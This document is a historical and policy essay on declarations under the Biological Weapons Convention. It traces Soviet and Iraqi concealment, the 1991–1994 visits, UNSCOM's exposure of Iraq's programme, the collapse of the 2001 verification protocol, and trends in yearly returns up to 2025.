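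Much less is known about the Biopreparat entries. Meselson and colleagues do not name the eight civilian centres, and the released cables do not show whether the institutes at Obolensk and Koltsovo were among them. Soviet officials either declared these institutes and gave a false account of their purpose, and perhaps of their funding, which the rules also covered, or left out two of the most important sites in the programme. President George H. W. Bush told Congress in February 1991 that at least some sites were missing: "not all of these facilities were contained in the Soviet declaration" (quoted by Meselson in the 1991 newsletter of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute). Bush's published report did not name the missing sites.

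The 1987 rules also allowed governments to omit some facilities without lying. The rules covered research centres and laboratories, so a government could argue that they did not apply to a production plant such as Stepnogorsk. In October 1989 the American biologist Joshua Lederberg suggested to Soviet colleagues that states should also declare plants that produced pathogens, but the 1991 conference added only factories for human vaccines.

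### How closely the Americans read the returns

American officials studied the first Soviet return and had questions about its entry for a facility in Sverdlovsk. In July 1988 the State Department told its Moscow embassy that the facility was reportedly at the same location as the military installation that Washington blamed for the 1979 anthrax outbreak. The Soviet government had supplied street addresses, which the department thought insufficient because no foreigner could visit. The department asked for maps, diagrams or coordinates, and specifically whether the unit was in or near "Military Cantonment 19", its name for Compound 19. In the same message it described the Soviet return as "a constructive action".

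Smidovich replied on 11 August. The US Embassy in Moscow's *Soviets Provide More Info on Sverdlovsk* (1988) reports that he provided information on the location and a 21-page paper on the outbreak. He said his government was under "no obligation" to supply any of it and was doing so in a spirit of openness. Legally he was right, because the CBMs were only politically binding. He then complained that the American return had arrived two months late and gave an incomplete picture of laboratories doing contract work for the Defense Department. It was reasonable to ask about contract work, but the complaint also put the United States on the defensive in a conversation that had begun with Soviet anthrax.

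The Soviet answer about the location was wrong or incomplete. That November, Meselson sent an arms control official at the State Department two enlarged satellite photographs so the official could check coordinates in the city, apparently those the Soviet government had provided. In December the Soviet government corrected its information. The following May an American official raised the matter again with Sergei Kislyak, a diplomat at the Soviet embassy, according to the US State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989). The Americans asked for further clarification of the Sverdlovsk site and proposed that the two countries exchange lists of scientific papers from their declared laboratories.

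These exchanges are the best evidence that the returns had some use. The Americans could ask about a specific entry, and the Soviet government felt enough pressure to answer and then correct its answer. But the Americans had suspected the site since 1980. The released parts of the cables show no official questioning an entry, or a missing entry, about Biopreparat, though the passages that censors removed may include such questions.

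A visit in October 1989 shows the same weakness. Lederberg and several colleagues went to the military medicine institute in Leningrad that the Soviet government had declared. According to the National Academy of Sciences (1989), its director, Major General Victor Vladimirov, told them that his staff did no classified work and offered to show them a P3 laboratory. The Americans called the visit unprecedented and found the equipment comparatively primitive. Zilinskas's table of the main offensive sites does not include this institute, so the hosts may well have been telling the truth. Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Biopreparat institute in the same city and defected later that month.

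### Pasechnik and the visits of 1991

Pasechnik was in Paris on a business trip when he contacted the British embassy. British officials flew him to England, where Christopher Davis of the Defence Intelligence Staff and David Kelly, a government microbiologist, were among those who questioned him. He described the part of the programme that Western intelligence had missed. He said that Biopreparat was a weapons organisation, that its scientists had developed plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics, and that his own institute had worked on ways of turning agents into fine powders and spreading them.

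London and Washington did not make public what they had learned. They were negotiating with Mikhail Gorbachev over strategic weapons and the future of Germany, and an open accusation could have helped his opponents at home. In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint private protest. Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, raised the matter with Gorbachev within weeks. Soviet officials denied the charge but eventually agreed to let American and British experts visit, provided that a Soviet team could visit American sites.

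In January 1991 the experts went to four Biopreparat institutes, at Lyubuchany, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad. Their chief host was Ken Alibek, then the organisation's deputy director. He later said that staff had removed or disguised equipment, cleaned laboratories and rehearsed the cover story that their work was defensive. During the visits, the hosts used up time with speeches, long meals and slow journeys.

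The concealment only partly succeeded. At Obolensk the visitors found a steel chamber for testing aerosols. The hosts said the light inside was broken, and one of them tried to stop Davis from using a torch. Dents in the metal suggested explosions, but the hosts said tools had caused them. At Koltsovo a staff member told Kelly that the institute worked with smallpox, which by international agreement only one laboratory in Moscow and one in Atlanta were supposed to hold. More senior staff then denied this.

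Kelly, Davis and their colleagues left convinced that the programme was offensive, but they had found no weapon or document that would prove it to others. Meselson and colleagues had argued that banned work cannot survive openness, and that inspectors who can enter any room and talk to anyone will learn a great deal even if they find no contraband. The visits partly support this argument. The visitors learned from a careless remark about smallpox and a quarrel over a torch because they were in the building to witness them. But they were experts following a defector's directions, at sites the Soviet government had wanted to keep closed. Scientists on a courtesy tour of a declared laboratory had no such advantage.

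Secrecy also kept outside experts from using what governments knew. In his June 1991 article, Meselson, one of the best-informed private citizens in the field, wrote that there seemed to be no movement towards inviting foreigners to any of the facilities that the United States had accused, "in Sverdlovsk or elsewhere". American and British officials had toured four Biopreparat institutes five months earlier, and both governments had already concluded that the returns he was arguing about in public were false.

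The third Review Conference, that September, had much the same problem. The delegates expressed concern that some states had "grave doubt" about compliance in certain cases, without naming anyone. *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*, a catalogue by CBW Events, lists the Soviet Union among five states that contributed to a conference document on compliance dated 10 September. The delegates elected a Soviet representative as one of their twenty vice-presidents. They then added Form F, on which the Soviet government would have to state whether it had ever had an offensive programme.

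In December 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, Alibek joined the return visit to the United States. The team saw Fort Detrick in Maryland, Dugway, the former weapons plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, and the Salk Institute's vaccine unit at Swiftwater, Pennsylvania. Fort Detrick and Swiftwater had both appeared in the American return, so the Soviet government had had official descriptions of them for four years. Alibek later said that he had arrived believing the United States had a secret programme, and that the derelict buildings at Pine Bluff did much to change his mind. He also said that his superiors still wanted a report that found evidence of one. Because he was a senior weapons scientist, his account suggests that at least some people in the Soviet programme sincerely believed the American threat was real, and still believed this after the American declarations. He left Biopreparat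 early in 1992 and moved to the United States later that year, where he told officials about the Soviet programme. He had held a more senior position in it than Pasechnik.

### Yeltsin's admission and Form F

Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russian state, conceded early in 1992 that the Soviet Union had breached the treaty, and in April he banned the biological weapons work by decree. The newspaper *Izvestiya* reported the decree on 27 April under a headline that CBW Events lists as "Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived", which suggests that people in Russia had been misled as well as the treaty's other members.

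Form F was due for the first time that same April. Russia filed one in 1992, admitting to an offensive programme that had lasted from 1946 until March 1992. This remains the most important statement any government has made on a CBM form, because it amounts to a confession that a depositary of the treaty had violated it for seventeen years. The admission also contradicted four years of Soviet returns.

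But by the time Russian officials made this admission on the form, Pasechnik had been talking to the British for more than two years, foreign experts had been inside four institutes and the president had already conceded the point in public. The form therefore recorded what the governments most concerned already knew. No case shows that the Soviet Union would have given the same answer on Form F in 1988.

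American and British officials complained that the Russian declaration understated the programme's scale and included too little about production and Biopreparat's activities. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency later judged the declaration incomplete and misleading in certain areas, and reported that the returns for the next two years contained nothing new. Readers could learn from the declaration that an offensive programme had existed, and roughly when, but not how large it was, which weapons it had produced or whether all of it had stopped.

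Form F made this easy because it has only a few lines for a summary, and a state that fills them has complied. Part 2 of Form A requires floor areas, staff numbers and budgets for defensive laboratories. A government that admitted to an offensive programme therefore had to give less detail about it than a government with only a defensive programme had to give about its vaccine research.

### The Trilateral Statement and its collapse

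American and British officials did not believe that Yeltsin's decree had ended the whole programme. Most of the generals who had run its military part were still in place, and Yeltsin had chosen Anatoly Kuntsevich, a general from the Soviet chemical weapons programme, to oversee compliance. In September 1992 the three governments met in Moscow and issued what is usually called the Trilateral Statement.

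In a joint statement with Britain and the United States, Russia confirmed that it had ended offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines and closed the test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island. It also said it had halved the staff of its military biological programme and dissolved the department that ran the offensive work. Yeltsin had ordered an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute in response to British and American concerns. The three governments agreed that each could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, starting with Russia's. Visitors would have unrestricted access and could conduct interviews, take samples and make audio and video recordings, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. Working groups would settle the terms for visits to military sites.

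The access went far beyond the CBMs, and no other biological weapons arrangement had given foreigners as much. Between October 1993 and January 1994, American and British teams visited four Russian sites, including an animal vaccine plant at Pokrov and the reserve production plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk. All three had belonged to the wider weapons programme. Early in 1994, Russian teams visited three sites in the United States and one in Britain. One of the American sites was a factory at Vigo, Indiana, which the army had built during the Second World War to fill bombs with anthrax. The drug company Pfizer had since used it to make antibiotics.

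The working groups never agreed on terms for military sites. Talks continued until about 1996 and then lapsed without any side formally ending them. British and American inspectors never got into Kirov, Zagorsk or the military compound in Sverdlovsk under the agreement, although Soviet officials had listed sites in all three places in the 1987 return.

Western participants have generally blamed the Russian military, with good reason. Its officers had the most to hide, and they denied or minimised the Soviet programme even after Yeltsin had admitted it. Yeltsin depended on the army's loyalty, especially after he used troops against parliament in October 1993, so he was in a weak position to make the military open its laboratories.

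The terms of the statement also helped those who wanted it to fail. Because visits were reciprocal, Russia could treat the countries that had uncovered its violation as equally under suspicion, even though it had admitted the violation. Russian officials could ask about the wartime history of the Vigo factory and answer each request for access to a military laboratory with a request of their own. Pfizer had opened its plants to foreign inspectors to help resolve a dispute in which it had no part, and the experience did not make American drug companies more willing to accept inspections. The drafters had also postponed the hardest question, which was military access. Non-military access came at once, when political goodwill was greatest, but military access depended on negotiations that Russia had good reason to prolong.

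The American and British governments were unwilling to give up much to resolve this. They wanted Russia to secure its nuclear weapons, withdraw troops from its neighbours and continue economic reform, and they wanted Yeltsin to stay in power. The agreement was a political statement with no penalty for refusal. They could have gone to the Security Council under Article VI, but Russia had inherited the Soviet veto there.

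Scientific cooperation achieved more in some places than the formal process did. Foreign money helped former weapons scientists at institutes such as Koltsovo move into civilian research, and brought foreign colleagues into their laboratories for years at a time. Even so, NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports considerable uncertainty about how far Russia has dismantled the facilities it inherited. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that the military institutes were still closed to outsiders. He also wrote that since Vladimir Putin became president, senior Russian officials had claimed that the Soviet programme was purely defensive and broke no law, which contradicts the Form F their government filed in 1992.

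## Attempts to add inspections to declarations, 1991–2001

While American, British and Russian officials argued over access to Russian laboratories, UN inspectors were in Iraq checking its government's biological declarations. Iraq had just lost the Gulf War, so the Security Council could impose terms that no state would have accepted in ordinary negotiations. The inspectors did not work under the BWC. Iraq had signed the treaty on 11 May 1972 but took about two decades to ratify it, as Yang points out in *Biological Inspections in Iraq* (2014), and in the meantime it developed, tested and produced several biological weapons.

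Security Council resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 required Iraq to give up its biological and chemical weapons, its longer-range missiles and everything it used to develop or make them. Iraq could not freely export oil until the Council agreed that it had done so. Iraq would declare what it had, a new body called the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would check the declaration, and Iraq would then destroy the banned items under supervision. An exchange of letters that May allowed the inspectors to go anywhere without notice, copy records, interview staff, take samples and photograph sites from the air. The *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), by UNSCOM's successor UNMOVIC, describes these powers as unprecedented.

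### Iraq's changing account

Iraq's leaders decided in April 1991 to hide most of the biological programme. Their account then went through at least eight versions. UNSCOM compared these with its own findings in a report on Iraqi disarmament, *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999).

| Date | What Iraq declared | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
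| April 1991 | No biological weapons or related items | Iraq later admitted that it still had 157 biological bombs, 25 warheads and several thousand litres of agent |
| August 1991 | Military research on three bacteria at one site, Salman Pak, from 1986 to August 1990 | The programme began in 1973 and also produced weapons agents, at several sites |
| May 1992 | The same, in a first "full, final and complete disclosure" | Al Hakam and a vaccine plant, which Iraq called unconnected, were its main production sites |
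| March 1995 | A second full disclosure, which explained large imports of growth media as hospital supplies | Iraq had fabricated the supporting papers |
| 1 July 1995 | Large-scale production of agents, but no weapons | Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads |
| 4 August 1995 | A third full disclosure, with anthrax and botulinum toxin but still no weapons | Iraq withdrew it 13 days later |
| 17 August 1995 | Filled weapons, more agents and more sites | Iraq had also put aflatoxin, a poison from mould, into weapons |
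| June 1996 and September 1997 | Fourth and fifth full disclosures | UNSCOM rejected both as incomplete and not credible |

In May 1991 Iraq gave the UN a list of civilian sites that worked with microbes or had fermenters, the tanks in which microbes grow. According to UNMOVIC, the list included all four sites that Iraq later admitted using for weapons. Iraq had built Al Hakam, a complex in the desert 60 kilometres south-west of Baghdad, in 1988 to make weapons agents, but described it as a future factory for vaccines or single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microbes. Soviet officials had done much the same in 1987, when they declared their military institutes but lied about their purpose.

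### What the inspectors missed

By the time the first biological weapons inspectors arrived in August 1991, Iraqi staff had cleaned the production sites, removed records, renovated buildings and prepared cover stories.

Inspectors reached Al Hakam in September and found it odd. It had bunkers, widely separated buildings and air defences around the perimeter, and the economic case for making animal feed there was weak. But a foreign laboratory found no weapons agents in the samples, and the plant had so little protection against leaks that the inspectors assumed nobody would grow dangerous germs in it. UNMOVIC, their successor body, concluded in *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) that the inspectors had judged Iraq by the safety standards of developed countries, while the Iraqi staff had accepted more risk.

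Iraq deceived the inspectors more completely at Al Dawrah, a vaccine plant on the edge of Baghdad. A foreign company had built it to make vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease, a livestock infection, and the plant did so until 1990, when the weapons programme took it over to produce botulinum toxin. Inspectors visited repeatedly between 1991 and 1995. They recognised that the equipment could make weapons agents, but saw no changes to the original design, took no samples and concluded that the plant was legitimate. In October 1991 a chemical weapons team supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs without realising that Iraq had made them for biological agents, even though the bombs had black stripes and an unusual inner coating.

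Foreign intelligence was little help in finding sites. Governments sent UNSCOM the names of places they suspected, and inspectors found that none of these places had been part of the programme. No government named Al Hakam, the vaccine plant or Al Fudaliyah, which were all production sites.

By 1994 some people at UNSCOM thought the question of Iraq's biological weapons was nearly closed. According to CBW Events, which cites a former UNSCOM official, the internal report on one inspection that year concluded that UNSCOM already knew all there was to know, a conclusion that infuriated some of the inspection team. UNSCOM had some of the strongest inspection powers in the history of arms control, but it later admitted that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years. It also admitted that its favourable conclusions had generally rested on taking Iraq's declarations at face value, which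 is the mistake that critics of unchecked declarations usually warn about.

### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth media

Import figures discredited Iraq's account. Bacteria need a nutrient mixture, called a growth medium, to multiply. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections, while a weapons plant needs tonnes of it. Late in 1994 UNSCOM discovered that an Iraqi import agency had bought about 39 tonnes in 1988. Iraq replied that the purchase was for hospitals and that its size was a one-off mistake.

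Inspectors could check this explanation, and in April 1995 the United Nations (1995) reported the evidence against it. By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the agency had bought nearly two centuries' supply of a product that the makers guaranteed for four or five years. The media came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, although diagnostic laboratories normally buy packs of a kilogram or less because a medium spoils quickly once opened. The shipment left out the types that hospitals used most, and the types it included were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin. Meanwhile, the health ministry kept ordering its own small packs, in one case only months after the agency had bought more than two tonnes of the same media.

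Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, and that rioters destroyed them and all the paperwork after the war. None had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and nobody had tried to resupply the hospitals, although plenty remained in storage. Iraqi officials produced documents to show that the deliveries had taken place, then conceded that they had "recreated" the documents.

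The import figures let inspectors check the hospital story, which they could otherwise only have believed or doubted. Every detail that Iraq added gave them something else to check, and the details kept proving false. The forged papers further weakened Iraq's account, because a government with an innocent surplus has no obvious reason to forge receipts. Later drafts also helped inspectors see what Iraq was hiding. A team reviewing a new draft in July 1995 noticed that Iraq had left gaps wherever an honest answer would have revealed filled weapons or a link to the military, and that the production figures seemed designed to account for the missing media.

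The case was still circumstantial. In April UNSCOM had concluded only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used the materials to make weapons agents. Other evidence, much of it from outside Iraq, supported this suspicion. A foreign supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax, which Iraq denied. Iraq had bought a dryer that could turn a bacterial slurry into particles of 1 to 10 micrometres, which disperse well in air. It had also falsified the certificate for a fermenter to hide from the seller that it was going to Al Hakam. During the spring, supporting governments sent UNSCOM more documents.

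### The admission and the defection

Iraq was also bargaining. In late May the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told UNSCOM's chairman that Iraq would settle the biological question if the inspectors first declared the missile, chemical and nuclear files closed, according to UNSCOM's *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995). On 1 July, after UNSCOM issued a report that Aziz considered partly favourable, Iraqi officials admitted in a brief oral presentation that Iraq had produced biological weapons agents in bulk at Al Hakam.

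Iraq was not rewarded for its admission. When the Security Council met ten days later to review the sanctions, the admission apparently led it to put off any thought of lifting the oil embargo, as Aita reported in *Iraqi Biological Arms Program Sets Back Lifting of Sanctions* (1995). The American ambassador, Madeleine Albright, said Iraq had a "credibility problem". Her criticism was fair, but an Iraqi official deciding whether to admit the rest could see that the first honest statement had hurt the country.

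On 7 August Hussein Kamel, the general who had run the weapons programmes for much of their history, left Baghdad for Jordan. The government quickly blamed him for hiding information from the UN and from its own ministers, and invited the inspectors back. On 17 August it disowned the disclosure it had submitted that month and admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents just before the Gulf War. Three days later inspectors collected a large cache of documents on all the banned programmes. This sequence comes from UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995).

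Iraq admitted bulk production five weeks before Kamel left, mainly because it could not account for the growth media, although people often credit his defection with exposing the whole programme. The defection did lead Iraq to disclose the weapons, the additional agents and the two civilian production sites. UNSCOM's chairman first spoke to Kamel while returning from Baghdad, after Iraq had changed its story. At that point, Iraqi officials' fear of what Kamel would say seems to have mattered more than anything he had told the UN.

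Physical evidence came last. Laboratories found anthrax DNA on warhead fragments once inspectors knew which ones to test. In 1996, samples from dump sites at Al Hakam showed raised levels of anthrax spores. Iraq then demolished the whole complex under UN supervision.

The new account also meant that UNSCOM's totals for chemical munitions were wrong, because Iraq had previously declared the biological warheads and bombs as chemical ones.

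### A true statement that nobody could confirm

Iraq now said that it had destroyed all its biological weapons in 1991. After the American-led invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group judged in *Biological Warfare* (2004) that Iraq appeared to have destroyed them in 1991 and 1992, and the group found no sign of a military programme after 1996. But Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret and kept few records, so UNSCOM could not confirm the destruction despite some 70 biological inspections in eight years. Inspectors eventually accounted for 128 of the 157 bombs.

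Other governments remained suspicious of Iraq. Before the invasion, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, a CIA paper, stated that Iraq had given no credible proof of destroying its stockpiles and still had biological seed stock, the live cultures used to restart production. The paper was right about the seed stock, some of which an Iraqi official had kept until 2003. The Survey Group also learned of laboratories run by the Iraqi intelligence service that neither UN commission had known about. Years of inspections had therefore missed some facilities, and had not cleared Iraq of keeping weapons it no longer had.

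The inspections seem to have done better at preventing Iraq from restarting its programme. By October 1995 UNSCOM was monitoring 79 biological sites, including breweries and dairies, and had made over 150 visits in six months. Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, a former UNSCOM inspector, believes that this deterred Iraq from resuming the programme, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. The Survey Group likewise thought that monitoring had made secret use of civilian plants "complicated and risk laden". UNMOVIC wrote only that inspections combined with sanctions may have had this deterrent effect. Iraq was under both at once, so nobody can separate their effects.

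### The VEREX study

The BWC's members began to consider verification in September 1991, weeks after the first biological inspection in Iraq. Their Review Conference that month, which also expanded the yearly forms, appointed a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to identify and examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The mandate excluded the political question of whether states should adopt any of these measures, which made it easier for doubtful governments, including the United States, to agree to the study.

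The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures. Some could be carried out from a distance. These included reading scientific publications, comparing data on trade in materials, using satellites and collecting declarations. Others required access to a site, where inspectors might interview staff, look for key equipment, audit records, take samples, examine workers' medical condition or leave instruments running. For each measure, the experts asked how much it would reveal, whether it could distinguish banned work from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it might affect research and commercial secrets.

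The experts found no single measure that would be enough, and Smithson notes in *Annotation for Germ Gambits* that they considered a combination the most effective. In their September 1993 report, they concluded that some of the measures would strengthen the treaty and could increase confidence that members were complying, but they did not promise that the measures would catch a determined cheat.

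Iraq soon showed in practice why inspectors needed to combine several kinds of evidence. A visit and samples had failed to expose Al Hakam, and the import data could not show where the missing growth media had gone. This evidence would have meant little without Iraq's declarations about what the site and the media were for. UNMOVIC drew the same lesson from the search for Iraq's nerve agent VX, in which inspectors had needed purchase records, documents, interviews, defectors, suppliers and samples before they could prove what Iraq had done.

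### The draft protocol

In 1994 a special conference of the BWC's members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding addition to the treaty, usually called the protocol. The group met 24 times between 1995 and 2001, mostly under the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth.

By March 1997 the delegates had a rough draft, annexed to the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1997). They put square brackets around any wording still in dispute, including the word "verification" before "protocol". Most of the draft's subjects came from the yearly forms. New proposals covered sites that worked with listed germs, large fermentation plants, chambers for testing aerosols and some kinds of genetic modification.

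Small differences in wording would have determined whether states had to declare sites like Iraq's. The draft extended the reporting of vaccine factories to animal vaccines, but that text was in brackets, meaning delegates had not yet agreed whether a plant like Al Dawrah would have to be declared. One option for fermentation plants applied only to those with safety features such as filtered exhaust air, so it might not have covered poorly protected production halls like Al Hakam's. A broader option covered any plant that fermented microbial products in closed systems. Another proposal would have required states to report transfers of listed agents, toxins and equipment, but it did not mention growth media.

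In March 2001 Tóth circulated a 210-page compromise text, which created an international organisation to run three kinds of check:

- **Random visits.** A small team would visit declared sites chosen by lot, with about two weeks' notice, to see whether the declaration was accurate. The host would control what the team saw.
- **Clarification.** If a declaration looked wrong, or a site seemed to be missing, the organisation or another member could ask for an explanation. Consultations would follow, and then a visit if the host agreed.
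- **Investigations.** A member that suspected a breach could request an investigation, either inside a particular facility or in an area where people, animals or plants had been exposed to a germ or toxin. The organisation's executive council would have a say in whether it went ahead.

An area investigation would have suited an event like the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The random visits were much weaker than UNSCOM's inspections, and the vaccine plant at Al Dawrah would probably have passed a random visit.

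### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the text and that no redrafting would make the approach acceptable.

He mainly objected that the protocol would not catch cheats. So many ordinary laboratories and factories can make weapons agents that any workable list would cover only a fraction of them, and a violator could use an unlisted site or hide the evidence before a visit. He also argued that visits would put honest participants at risk, because foreign inspectors might pick up commercial secrets from American drug and biotechnology companies or learn which germs American defences could not handle. Finally, he said, a good report from inspectors might give other governments undeserved confidence in a state.

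Critics saw a contradiction in calling the visits too weak to find weapons but intrusive enough to reveal secrets. Both claims can be true, because a violator would hide its work while an honest company would give inspectors access. But the size of each risk then matters, and Mahley did not estimate either in his statement.

The European Union's members and many other participants regretted the decision. They had been willing to finish the negotiations on the basis of Tóth's text, though many had wanted something stronger. They argued that even modest checks would make cheating harder and riskier than it was with none. There were obstacles besides the United States, as delegates were still far apart on visits and on export controls, which Iran and some other developing countries wanted to loosen.

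The scholars Meselson and Smithson argued that the decision undermined efforts to stop the spread of biological weapons and conflicted with American warnings about Iraq. Marie Isabelle Chevrier had published an article on the text that May, titled "A Necessary Compromise", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Marie Chevrier*. In November 2002 a group of non-governmental organisations launched the BioWeapons Prevention Project in response to the collapse of the talks, according to BWPP.

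### Testing the objections

The fear for trade secrets was the easiest to test. Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Brazil and other states held practice visits at vaccine plants, companies and laboratories during the 1990s, and generally reported that a team could check a declaration without learning confidential details. These results are some evidence, but the hosts were volunteers, and a company might have worried more if the team had included inspectors from a competitor's country. Practice visits to defence laboratories could have tested the risk to biodefence in a similar way, though a government would have had good reason not to publish the results.

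Iraq is the best evidence on whether inspectors would catch a cheat, since the practice visits had honest hosts, and it partly supports Mahley. Inspectors with far greater powers visited the Al Dawrah plant for four years and judged it legitimate, although it had made botulinum toxin in 1990. They eventually exposed the programme by comparing declarations with trade records, which the random visits would not have involved. A stronger protocol might therefore have answered his objection better than no protocol, although he had ruled out any version.

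UNSCOM's mistaken conclusions about Iraq before 1995 also give some support to the warning about false confidence. No trial could have tested this warning in advance, because it depended on how governments would interpret a favourable report. The existing returns could already mislead readers without any site inspections.

At the Review Conference that December, the American delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The other members refused, and the conference adjourned for a year. The treaty's members did not agree to formal work on verification again until 2022.

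## How many states file returns, and who reads them, 1987–2026

After the protocol talks collapsed in 2001, the yearly forms remained the treaty's only formal tool for showing other governments what a state was doing in biology. Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2024) observe in *BWC confidence-building measures* that the collapse of the talks drew more attention to the forms. In 2006 a Review Conference created the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a UN office in Geneva that the states parties pay for. It had three staff until the 2022 conference approved a fourth. The unit collects the returns, passes them to governments, counts them and helps states prepare them.

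The convention's Implementation Support Unit has no mandate to judge whether the returns are true. Its chief, Daniel Feakes, told delegates in August 2025 that returns are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", according to a United Nations transcript (2025). He seems to have meant "declarations" in the stricter sense of statements that someone will check. The only official measure of the system is how many states take part.

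### The number of returns

Few states filed in 1987, and no more than half of the members filed in any year before 2021. By August 2025 the archive held just over 2,300 returns, or about 60 a year since the exchange began. Filings rose to a small peak in 2016, when a Review Conference drew attention to the subject, and dipped the next year, according to CBW Events. They have risen since. On 30 November 2023 the ISU announced that the year's total had reached 100 for the first time (BioWeapons Prevention Project 2023).

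| Year of filing | Returns | Date of the count | Share of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 30 November 2023 | 54% |
| 2023 | 104 or 106 | 2024 or later | 56% or 57% |
| 2024 | 113 | after the end of the year | 60% |
| 2025 | 102 | mid-August 2025 | 54% |
| 2025 | 108 | 12 September 2025 | 57% |

The percentages assume 185 members in 2023, 187 at the end of 2024 and 189 in 2025, after Comoros and Kiribati joined.

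Shearer and colleagues count 104 returns for 2023, and CBW Events counts 106. Late filing explains the difference better than duplicate copies do. States may submit a return at any time after the 15 April deadline, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit*, and CBW Events published its figure nine months after Shearer and colleagues' Johns Hopkins article appeared, so two late returns would account for the gap. Shearer and colleagues did leave out four extra copies, but adding them back would give 108. Belgium and the United States each submitted a public version and a restricted one, Canada filed in English and French, and Tajikistan filed in English and Russian.

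Late returns also make it risky to compare a mid-year total with another year's final total. The 102 returns received by August 2025 look like a fall from 113 in 2024, but the ISU had received only 88 by the same point a year earlier. About 25 states must therefore have filed in the last four and a half months of 2024. For this reason, the United Nations background paper of September 2025, which gives the figure of 108, predicted another record. The 2026 total will likewise keep rising after the year ends. The ISU publishes a running count on its portal, *CBM Report Submissions*.

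The number of states that met the April deadline rose from 39 in 2020 to 67 in 2025. But fewer states file reliably than the totals suggest. Sixty-three states, a third of the membership, filed every year from 2020 to 2025, and the others file irregularly. The UN paper counts a state as a regular participant if it filed in three of the past five years. By that generous standard, 13 of the treaty's 19 members in the Middle East are regular participants. Twelve of the 19 had filed by September 2025.

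### Training and the money behind it

Much of the recent growth comes from states filing for the first time. In 2020, 62 states, about a third of the members, had never filed. By August 2025 the number had fallen to 35, fewer than one in five, even though new states kept joining the treaty and each added to the count until it filed. One state sent its first return in 2020, and nine did so in the first seven and a half months of 2025.

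Feakes attributed the rise to more outreach by his unit and more interest from states. Between 2022 and August 2025 the ISU ran 55 training events on the forms, at the request of states, for 1,888 people from 145 member states and one non-member. Officials from 22 countries explained at these events how they compile their returns. Comoros joined the treaty in February 2025 and held a national workshop that July on its treaty duties, including the forms.

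The figures fit the claim that training helped, but they don't show how much. More member states have sent people to a training event than have ever filed in a single year, so states that attend often don't file, or don't file every year. Interest in biological threats also grew for other reasons in these years, including a pandemic. To measure the effect of training, the ISU would have to compare states that asked for it with similar states that did not, and Feakes presented no such comparison.

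The funding behind the rise in returns is not guaranteed. Voluntary contributions from outside donors paid for most of the outreach and for the electronic filing platform that the ISU opened in 2018 and rebuilt in March 2024. The European Union, for instance, funded a 2024 workshop in Qatar for officials from the Middle East and North Africa. Feakes warned that the progress "could be reversed" if the contributions stopped.

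A higher count may also include less complete returns, because a state that sends one form adds as much to the yearly total as one that describes its whole defence programme. Japan has promoted a step-by-step method in which a new participant files one form in its first year, perhaps the list of laws, and adds others as it gathers the information. Supporters argue that some data are better than none, and delegates who discussed the method in 2025 wanted it to lead to full returns.

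### Why some states don't file

Shearer and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University carried out the fullest study of why states do or don't take part. Between May 2023 and January 2024 they held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries, of whom 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts. The researchers promised not to attribute remarks. They tagged passages in the transcripts and notes with 73 codes for subjects and opinions, and concentrated on themes that came up in at least ten interviews or on which officials and independent experts differed.

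This method is good for finding out what informed people think is wrong, but it cannot show whether they are right, because the team did not check any returns against other evidence. The sample also leans towards states that care about the treaty. The researchers invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries, and 11 states declined outright. Some of the independent experts, such as Marie Isabelle Chevrier, had criticised the forms in print for years, so their interviews don't independently confirm the older literature.

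The interviewees disagreed about whether states have to file at all. The 1986 conference called the measures politically binding. Some interviewees took this to mean that states must file, and pointed out that states also set the treaty's budget and meeting dates by consensus and treat those decisions as binding. Others said filing was voluntary because states had no legal duty to do it. Delegations were also divided. *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (CBW Events, 2025) reports that delegates restated their old positions at the August 2025 meeting, and that several suggested ending the dispute by making the returns compulsory.

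The other obstacle is the work of compiling a return. Relevant laboratories may belong to several ministries, universities and companies, and in many countries the official who compiles the return has no legal power to demand information from them. The first return takes by far the most effort, because in later years many officials update the previous one, which can carry mistakes forward from year to year.

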